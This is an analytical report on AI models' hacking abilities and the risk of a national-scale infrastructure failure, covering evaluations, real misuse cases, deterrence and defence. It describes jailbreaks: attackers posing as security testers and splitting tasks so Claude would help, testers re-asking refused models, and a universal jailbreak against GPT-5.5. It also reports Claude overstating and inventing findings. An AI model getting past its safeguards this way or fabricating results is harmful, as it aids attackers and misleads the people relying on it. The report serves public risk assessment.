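A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have strengthened against attack. The higher level therefore depends mostly on how well protected the targets are and how little human help the model needs.

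In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra, then still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical on 1 September, making it the first to reach that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards.

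OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents evidence of uneven quality. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects this score is too high because the model may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On these, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

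OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no technical hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It took no more than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

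Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI and Irregular can both be right, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Whether Astra's record counts as success against "many" critical systems is a judgement, and a company that applied the criterion more strictly could have left the model at High. The Zero Energy result makes the Critical rating easier to defend. Astra received only an objective and found its own way through a hardened network, which is close to the Critical condition about new strategies, although the network was simulated.

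Damage is not part of either condition. Halstead and Righetti's worm needs an "elite exploit", which works remotely, requires no click and gives the attacker administrator privileges. OpenAI's browser attack works only when the browser opens a particular file, and its operating-system attack requires an account on the machine. Irregular's closest example was a flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server over a network, but only with the database's own privileges. A model can reach Critical without having publicly produced the exploit that such a worm requires, but Astra seems to have come fairly close.

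### Tests on water, power and factory systems

In October 2026 the security vendor Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on water and power systems. It tested six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones. The three best produced a viable plan in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*.

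The study's total of 16,980 tests overstates the evidence for its 90 per cent figure. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the total down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs, and the 90 per cent comes only from the attempts at a complete plan. Frenos also gave the models much of what a real attacker would have to find out, including details of the target, a way in, the possible actions and the goal. The models had to put these in a workable order, and the researchers then checked the plans in a simulation, without carrying out an attack. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

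The other three frontier models scored only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Frenos did not name the ten models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out whether the weaker ones lacked the knowledge, refused to help or failed for some other reason. A low score may also understate the danger, because an attacker who can check plans and try again may need only one that works. The study separately counted the attack routes for which a model produced a working plan at least once.

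A test by the consultancy Booz Allen went further because the AI models acted on real equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated imitation of a factory, with hundreds of devices, genuine industrial controllers and a robotic arm. The models were told only the boundaries of the network and received no engineering documents or guidance on the equipment. They met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, and in one run went from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They needed a person's approval before doing anything that would have a physical effect.

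This is better evidence about OT than the Frenos study, though it also comes from a company that sells security work and that designed the test laboratory itself. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. But they saved time, since a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Security measures slowed the models, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found a way around these obstacles.

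### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict who uses their most capable closed models for hacking, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

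The shorter figure comes from narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the range called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether an open model gets stuck on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

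If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of projection, because open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A joint British and American assessment in July found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, still trailed the best American closed models at hacking. But in the Frenos study, the best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 per cent and beat three of the six frontier models, while the best American open-weight model scored 5.2 per cent.

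Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. A full run on a range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got further. An attacker with little money could therefore afford many attempts with DeepSeek.

### From one network to a country

A week-long national failure requires far more than any of these tests measured. The most obvious difference is that real networks have people defending them. "Zero Energy" had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major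 Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's results support his caution. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at tasks that tested evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although it did better than Sol at nearly everything else. Evasion is the skill that van der Merwe's grid attackers need most, because they have to stay hidden at dozens or hundreds of sites while they prepare.

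That is little comfort to an organisation without a capable security team. Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards its result as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could have helped the models. The range was also unusual in being small, having no real users or leftover old systems, and not using the cloud services on which most organisations now depend. The effect of these differences is harder to judge.

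Unfamiliar equipment looks like a weaker barrier than it did a year ago. Models have finished "Cooling Tower" and operated Booz Allen's controllers, so they can handle at least some industrial systems without expert help. Breaking a large generator or transformer still takes knowledge of that machine and of how the grid around it will respond. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a worry at the security firm Kaspersky that industrial companies are giving this knowledge to public AI models by asking them for help with equipment problems. An attacker may not always need it. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. Such an interruption would probably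 be brief and local.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they need to break into every target or only some of them. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who needed to break into every one of ten similar networks would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. But an attacker who could try 20 networks and needed any ten would almost always succeed, for about $3,400 in computing costs at the median price. Both calculations assume that no victim warns the others, which becomes less likely with each attempt.

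AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled. Someone using the public version of GPT-6 Astra must get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves about one request in 12 for the monitoring to catch. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

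GPT-5.5 offers a rough check on how soon disasters follow high scores on hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI released it to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, and no national-scale failure followed in the next seven months. This is modest evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about an equally capable open-weight model, whose users would not be monitored, or about the considerably stronger models that came later.

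A model gets a perfect score on "Zero Energy" once it gains control. It does not have to damage anything, choose a target whose failure would make others fail, or keep a service offline while engineers rebuild it. AISI plans to add active defenders and real-time incident response to its ranges. A range that came close to testing for a national-scale failure would also need several different utilities that depend on one another, and people who spend a week trying to restore them.

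## How attackers have used AI so far

Real attackers have used AI mostly to steal data and login details. The AI's autonomy has changed quickly since late 2025. Autonomy here means how much of an attack the AI carries out without a person choosing or approving the next step.

### An espionage campaign with human approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to direct many copies of Claude at once. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of them.

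Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and their software split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen logins on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

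People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

The operators had good reason to check Claude's findings, which it often overstated and sometimes invented. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

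The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers also use. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it involved about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers use. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques together. The reported harm was stolen information, with no sabotage.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

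Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Four of them show how widely the method had spread.

| Attackers | Work done by AI | Work done by people | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group whose methods fit state espionage | Ran phishing, searched victims' networks, rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Made each targeting decision, refined the AI's instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African government authority |
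| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Hunted for exposed logins, worked out how each victim's systems fitted together, copied data | Set general goals, demanded payment | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software supplier, among many other victims |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Searched for new software flaws around the clock, scouted foreign government networks | Built the system, used its results, took part in some intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted |
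| One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, helped write an exploit | Chose the cause, published the stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The Chinese-speaking group targeted 50 organisations. Anthropic describes three successes, in which the group took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

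Although two members of that group were undergraduates, the group's AI agents found several unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may be worthless, given Claude's record of overstatement. But Halstead and Righetti think that finding and exploiting new flaws is the step that holds back people who would release a worm. Their standard is an exploit that works on more than 10 million machines, and outsiders can't tell whether any flaw in the security product comes near it because Anthropic did not name the product.

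The activist's campaign is perhaps the best evidence of AI making attackers more capable. One person broke into a third of the organisations on a long list and built a service that let anyone search for members of a political movement by name. Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its judgement is informed, but nobody measured what the same people could have done without AI.

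Anthropic found no attackers using Mythos or Fable, its most capable models for hacking, and it attributes this partly to the models' safeguards. The attackers therefore did all this without those two models.

### ARTEX and the ConnectWise compromise

ARTEX is a free program that uses a team of AI agents to carry out a goal written in ordinary language. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Criminals and spies were using it by August, according to a warning the FBI issued on 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and the attackers had little to do after setting the objective.

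ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. On the attackers' systems that researchers examined, the most common choice was DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap and capable, and they showed no visible sign of refusing when users described the job as a security test. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that the developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

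The best-known attack went through ConnectWise, a company whose cloud backup service has many business customers. According to the FBI document, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream customer environments. However, Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes the bureau as saying the attackers "attempted authentication against" that many environments, and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* also describes attempted sign-ins.

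iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7 per cent of the 2,250. The 162 is the safer figure to use because Huntress counted compromises, not just attempts to sign in. The article also reports that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China.

Accounts of another ARTEX campaign differ even more. iAfrica reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda had used the program against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike, but reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. One of the outlets may have counted attempts as breaches. If nine is about right, fewer than one in 20 of the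 targeted organisations was compromised.

Attackers also used ARTEX for plenty of ordinary crime. They took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. South Korean police separately arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

None of this was stealthy. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces conspicuous traffic, although it works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Ordinary security software blocked the agents in one set of attempts to reach the central servers that control a company's accounts. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than the model before it.

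### An attack system with no human approvals

As of September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). They had seen a fairly close case that spring, in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in less than six hours.

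On 16 November, Google reported that its analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system monitored security updates to popular web software, compared the old and new code to find the flaw each update fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit for it without human approval. The server also held stolen data, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

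Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* is accurate except for its headline, which overstates the attack's autonomy. Google found that AI carried out two stages, discovering flaws and exploiting them, without people. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from an intrusion that is autonomous at every stage. A person still had to build exploit_agent and give it access to AI models. Google did not report how much damage exploit_agent did.

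The system exploits flaws that already have fixes, so an organisation that installs updates at once is protected from it. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale. Some operators of essential services update slowly or cannot update at all, so they may gain little from a fix that attackers can also use to find the flaw.

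Zero-days are rarer, and AI's effect on them is less clear. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that attackers used an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, until the number jumped to 22 in August. The number of exploits of all kinds almost doubled between January and August. One month doesn't establish a trend in zero-days, but the overall rise in exploits fits Hultquist's description.

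### Attacks on industrial controllers

In 2026 the US government warned repeatedly about attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that directly run equipment such as pumps and valves. Nobody has publicly established that Iran used AI to attack American waterworks, though readers could easily get that impression from the warnings.

The evidence about Iran comes from an advisory that US agencies issued in April and updated in July. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that attackers affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers in several critical sectors, interrupting operations and costing the victims money. They had also tried to load malicious files and alter the data on operators' screens. The agencies first warned about Rockwell Automation equipment, then added Siemens and Schneider Electric. Attackers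 hardly need AI to find controllers that anyone can reach online, and the agencies urged owners to limit direct connections between controllers and the internet.

The evidence about AI comes from a different advisory, which the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies published on 19 August. The agencies warned of an "active threat" to all Siemens S7 controllers from hackers they did not identify, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. They said these hackers were using AI to dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to develop working exploits. They listed equipment damage and cascading failures as possible results but did not report that either had happened.

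Water systems in Minnesota had at least 30 incidents on 26 and 27 July. Outside experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally linked the incidents to Iran by the time of the August advisory, and President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible.

The August advisory is the most important item in this record for anyone worried about a national-scale failure, even though the attackers have not been identified. Attacks on physical equipment used to require scarce specialists, and several government agencies now believe that AI is making some of that expertise easier to get. An attacker who gets into a controller still has to know what to change and how to make the effect last. Attackers had also used AI in January 2026 to try to get into a Mexican water utility. The later French refrigeration attack showed that tampering with one common type of equipment can disrupt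 hundreds of sites, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in it.

After breaking into an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates also claimed they could remotely control the current going to electric-car chargers in customers' homes, according to Anthropic. Criminals demanding money have reason to exaggerate, but if the claim was true, thieves looking for customer data had accidentally found a way to change electricity demand in many homes at once.

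### How much crime AI accounts for

Most cybercrime still doesn't need autonomous AI. Orange Cyberdefense found no fully automated, AI-led attack among the thousands of extortion incidents it has counted since 2020. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, says most criminals still get in by phishing.

Neither point rules out heavy use of AI. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report used AI to run its phishing. People made decisions in every operation in the table above, so a strict definition of "fully automated" would exclude all of these operations. Orange's zero therefore shows that criminals have not removed people from extortion, but it gives little indication of how many people they still need.

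Extortion doesn't seem to have grown any faster in 2026, when AI attack tools spread widely, than it did in 2025. Orange counted 7,500 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, a pace that would bring the year to about 10,000, some 41 per cent more than in 2025. Univers Freebox's *Don’t Go to the Police* reports, citing Orange's annual review, that the number of victims had already grown by 44.5 per cent in 2025.

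The comparison is rough because the same review reports that victims have only tripled since 2020, while the incident counts rise almost fivefold. The two series probably cover different periods or count different things. Extortion gangs may also be short of something AI does not supply, such as people to negotiate and launder the money.

### Lower costs and the largest possible attack

Anthropic argues that AI autonomy reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from victims who were previously not worth the trouble. If that is right, AI should produce many more attacks of roughly the usual size. People sometimes restate this as a claim that autonomy has made attacks easier without raising the maximum damage.

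The evidence that costs have fallen is strong. A single activist ran a campaign against dozens of organisations, and ARTEX is free. Help Net Security reported that Google's analysts described paying for the best models and computing power as one of the main barriers to using AI for attacks. But many attackers now steal both, and Google's incident responders have seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in one day.

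Amazon described an operation in which agents billed to stolen AI accounts searched for more accounts to steal, according to The Vanguard USA. This weakens Rob Lee's argument that the cost of computing limits swarms of AI agents. The limit doesn't disappear, because a provider can still cancel a stolen account once somebody notices.

The claim about maximum damage is much less certain, partly because Anthropic wrote about the attacker's payoff, not the losses to everyone else. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline received about $4.4 million, while thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. AI could make such disruptions larger without increasing ransoms.

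The documented cases fit the stronger claim so far. They involved familiar methods, and Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. None caused damage approaching NotPetya's. But nearly all the attackers wanted secrets or money, and such attackers rarely try to do as much damage as possible, so the absence of greater damage is poor evidence of what AI would add for a state at war.

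Cheaper attacks can also make the worst outcome worse by increasing the number of attempts. In Maillart and Sornette's data, a breach ten times as large was only about five times as rare. If that pattern held and AI made data breaches ten times as common without changing anything else, the largest breach in a typical year would become about 27 times as large. The real increase would probably be smaller, since Anthropic expects many of the extra attacks to fall on minor targets with less to lose. But the largest breach would stay the same size only if almost none of the extra attacks reached a major target.

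Van der Merwe's blackout requires coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of sites, and these AI systems have started to run many intrusions at once. They are still bad at the rest of what such an attack requires. An attacker who needs to get into a particular set of power companies can't rely on a method that succeeds at nine organisations in 200 and alerts many of the others. The ConnectWise case suggests a more efficient route, in which one supplier gives an attacker a chance at thousands of its customers. That would worry a grid operator more than many separate break-ins would, but only if the supplier's access extended to the operator's OT.

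### Gaps and biases in the reports

AI developers see only what happens on their own platforms, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. The attackers' preference for Chinese models on ARTEX suggests that American companies miss a large part of the activity. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines may not appear in any developer's records. When a developer finds an attacker, it bans the account and can then no longer see what the attacker does.

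Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. These cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI but almost useless for estimating how often attackers do it.

Careless attackers are easier to find. Google discovered exploit_agent because its operator left the server exposed, and researchers could count ARTEX control panels only where users had failed to hide them. Google's analysts observed that current tools "trade stealth for velocity", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). That is true of the tools they found, but they would be less likely to notice a quieter one. The most capable states can build their own systems and have the most to lose from discovery, so they can probably do more than the public record shows.

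The companies also have a commercial interest in overstating the threat. Google promoted its own AI security products when it announced the November findings, and Anthropic ended its 2025 account by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had invented results, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to advertise the model. The companies' descriptions are a poor measure of how much attackers' use of AI has changed. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In September the group described a gradual maturation, and in November it announced that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

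Outsiders can check some of these claims. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), one critic asked after the 2025 report for technical traces that defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic published such traces for several of its 2026 cases, and the FBI published them for ARTEX.

Official documents sometimes repeat private research without independently confirming it. The FBI supports many of its statements about ARTEX with footnotes to research by private companies, and news outlets then report those statements as the FBI's findings. A vendor's blog post, a government warning and a dozen headlines can therefore all be based on the same piece of research.

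## Motive, deterrence and defence

Most of the attackers caught using AI wanted secrets or money. Causing a national-scale failure would take an attacker who wants the damage itself or is willing to risk it. The governments best able to cause one have mostly had good reasons not to.

### Why capable states hold back

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A government that blacked out an American region for a week would have to expect retaliation, perhaps with missiles, and could not be sure how far the conflict would escalate. It would also use up its access to the utilities' networks. Hackers inside a network can continue spying and keep the option of sabotage only while they remain undetected. After a blackout, engineers would search every machine and warn other utilities what to look for.

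Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that it is hard to establish who carried out an intrusion and harder to prove that a government approved it. This probably matters less for the very largest attacks, because only a handful of states could mount them. AI could extend that ability to others. If criminal gangs and political groups had it, a state could hide among them, and the victim would be reluctant to strike a nuclear power on a guess.

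Deterrence has already failed to prevent an attack short of a national catastrophe. The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, which Poland blames on Russian intelligence, could have cut off heat in midwinter in a NATO country that was not at war. The evidence that capable states hold back is therefore strong only for attacks much larger than that one.

### Volt Typhoon and plans for wartime

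Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that American agencies found inside communications, energy, transport and water networks. According to Withers, its operators moved through these networks collecting login details and studying the systems. The choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and US intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

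A war over Taiwan is the most obvious situation in which China might attack American infrastructure. Power and transport failures around ports and bases could slow American forces, and outages at home might turn the public against the war. But an attacker with access to a utility's office network may still be unable to cut off service to its customers, and a government may prepare for such an attack without having decided to carry it out.

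If the American reading is right, the chance of a very large cyberattack depends heavily on the chance of war. Suppose, for illustration, that a war between the United States and China has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, and that there is a 25 per cent chance that hackers would cause a national-scale failure during it. The risk is then 0.5 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over a decade, even if nobody would launch such an attack in peacetime. Little of that risk would come from AI, since Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure before AI systems could hack on their own. The war itself would probably do far more harm than the cyberattack.

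### Why hacking has achieved less than armies hoped

Several political scientists doubt that even a state at war gains much from cyberattacks. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid used the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of an act of war as violent, a means to an end, and political in aim. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone replied a year later that wrecking machinery can be an act of war even if nobody dies. Their dispute is mostly about the definition of "war", which doesn't change how much harm a week without power would do.

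Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues that hacking gains an attacker little unless soldiers can exploit the confusion before the victim recovers, because the damage is usually temporary. A blackout alone captures no territory and leaves an angry enemy with its army intact. On this view, cyberattacks mainly help strong states that are already fighting. Lucas Kello objected in the same year that hacking can badly damage a country's economy and security without amounting to war. Gartzke's reasoning is convincing about governments that want territory or concessions, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from a group that wants only destruction.

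In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that the damage has been small because a hacking operation can rarely be fast, intense and well controlled at once. Hackers rely on hidden flaws in systems that other people designed, and they must stay unnoticed while they learn how those systems work. Hurrying leaves less time to learn the system, so the effects are weaker or less predictable. Doing more damage raises the risk of early discovery or of effects that spread too far. Of the five operations against Ukraine that he examined, the attacks on the power grid took long preparation and cut power for hours, while NotPetya did enormous damage but spread around the world.

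Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 broadly fits these theories. Withers recalls that many experts had predicted a sweeping cyber offensive, but hacking played a fairly modest part. He describes cyberattacks as "tactically fast but operationally slow" because the final commands take seconds, but a sophisticated operation can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. Commanders cannot know so far ahead which targets they will need to hit, so much of the preparation is wasted.

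In December 2023, hackers linked to Russia wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, many for days. The harm was serious, but rival networks kept working, which is the main reason to call the attack a near miss rather than a national-scale failure.

Withers argues that AI could remove the preparation bottleneck. In September 2025 he considered it speculative that an AI system could carry out a whole attack. Fifteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in hours. An AI agent inside a network would also need fewer instructions from outside. Defenders often find intruders by noticing the traffic that carries such instructions, as they did after Russian hackers tampered with SolarWinds software.

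AI may therefore weaken the part of Maschmeyer's theory that concerns speed, but its effect on the rest is less clear. An attacker still has to learn what a particular grid will do when equipment fails, and an agent that works faster than its commanders can follow would be harder to control. Withers adds that a country under automated attack might suffer irreversible harm before diplomats could act, and that this risk would push it to automate its own response. In that case, AI would make cyberattacks more useful in war and the war harder to stop.

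### Criminals and groups without restraints

Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay, and they need to avoid becoming a priority for the police. After Colonial Pipeline shut down in 2021, the gang responsible, DarkSide, said it wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society. It disbanded within days, and American investigators later recovered about half of the ransom. Attacks on hospitals show that criminals' restraint has since weakened, but even a reckless gang gains nothing from an outage so wide that its victims cannot pay. If criminals caused a national failure, it would probably be by accident, perhaps by attacking a supplier without realising how many organisations relied on it.

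A cult or terrorist cell that wants to cause damage has no ransom to collect, no long-term access to protect and often no territory that an enemy could bomb. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary by Andrew Faulhaber for the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), warns that terrorists and individuals, as well as states, may be able to mount large attacks with AI. Its main evidence is Mythos Preview's success at capture-the-flag hacking challenges, which is weak evidence for a claim about blackouts.

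Small groups matter most because AI can supply skill but does not change what people want. If the five most capable states became twice as good at hacking, the risk of a peacetime attack would hardly change, because lack of skill is not what stops them. If AI gave a thousand small groups that level of skill, and one in a thousand used it in a given year, there would be about one attempt a year.

Nobody knows the true fraction. Terrorists have so far preferred guns and bombs, perhaps because they lacked the skill to do much hacking, and perhaps also because a bombing is quick and can't be mistaken for a technical fault. GovAI's point about coordination also applies to them, because a cell that can break into one utility still has to manage dozens of intrusions at once. The danger from small groups becomes serious only if AI takes over the coordination too.

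### The balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attacking over defending, which analysts often measure by what each side must spend to succeed. Withers starts from the attacker's familiar advantage of needing only one way in, while the defender has to guard them all. Modern software has too many flaws for anyone to find and fix them all. Withers thinks AI has nevertheless helped defenders so far, because it can monitor huge networks continuously and because defenders can openly share what they learn.

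He gives three reasons why this might change. The first is automation of the whole attack, for the reasons above. The second is reliability, since an attacker can tolerate an AI system that fails half the time, whereas a defender's mistake may shut down the service it was meant to protect. The third is cost, since the best results increasingly come from letting a model run for a long time, and a defender has to pay for those long runs on everything it owns.

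If a company has 1,000 systems and a model needs $1,000 of computing to examine each one thoroughly, the company must spend $1 million to examine them all. An attacker can examine ten of them for $10,000 and hope that one has a usable flaw.

The economics favour defence most in popular products whose makers can update them quickly. The maker of a web browser, for example, can pay for one search and one fix, and protect everyone who installs the update. Defence benefits least in old, customised equipment with few buyers, like much of what runs a power plant. Prices also matter less over time, because the cost of using a model of any given ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. Withers says he gives more space to a shift in attackers' favour because it would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

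### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether defenders can use AI first. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable one. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

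Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The average repair took two weeks, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already repaired, so it makes the process look quicker than it was. The company's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 fixed (quoted in Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). May was early to judge, since the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days.

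By September the total had grown to 26,153 possible flaws, but fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a check by the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic reported 421 on its own dashboard. After five months, then, only about 8 per cent of the roughly 2,500 reports had led to repairs by Garrity's count, or about 17 per cent by Anthropic's.

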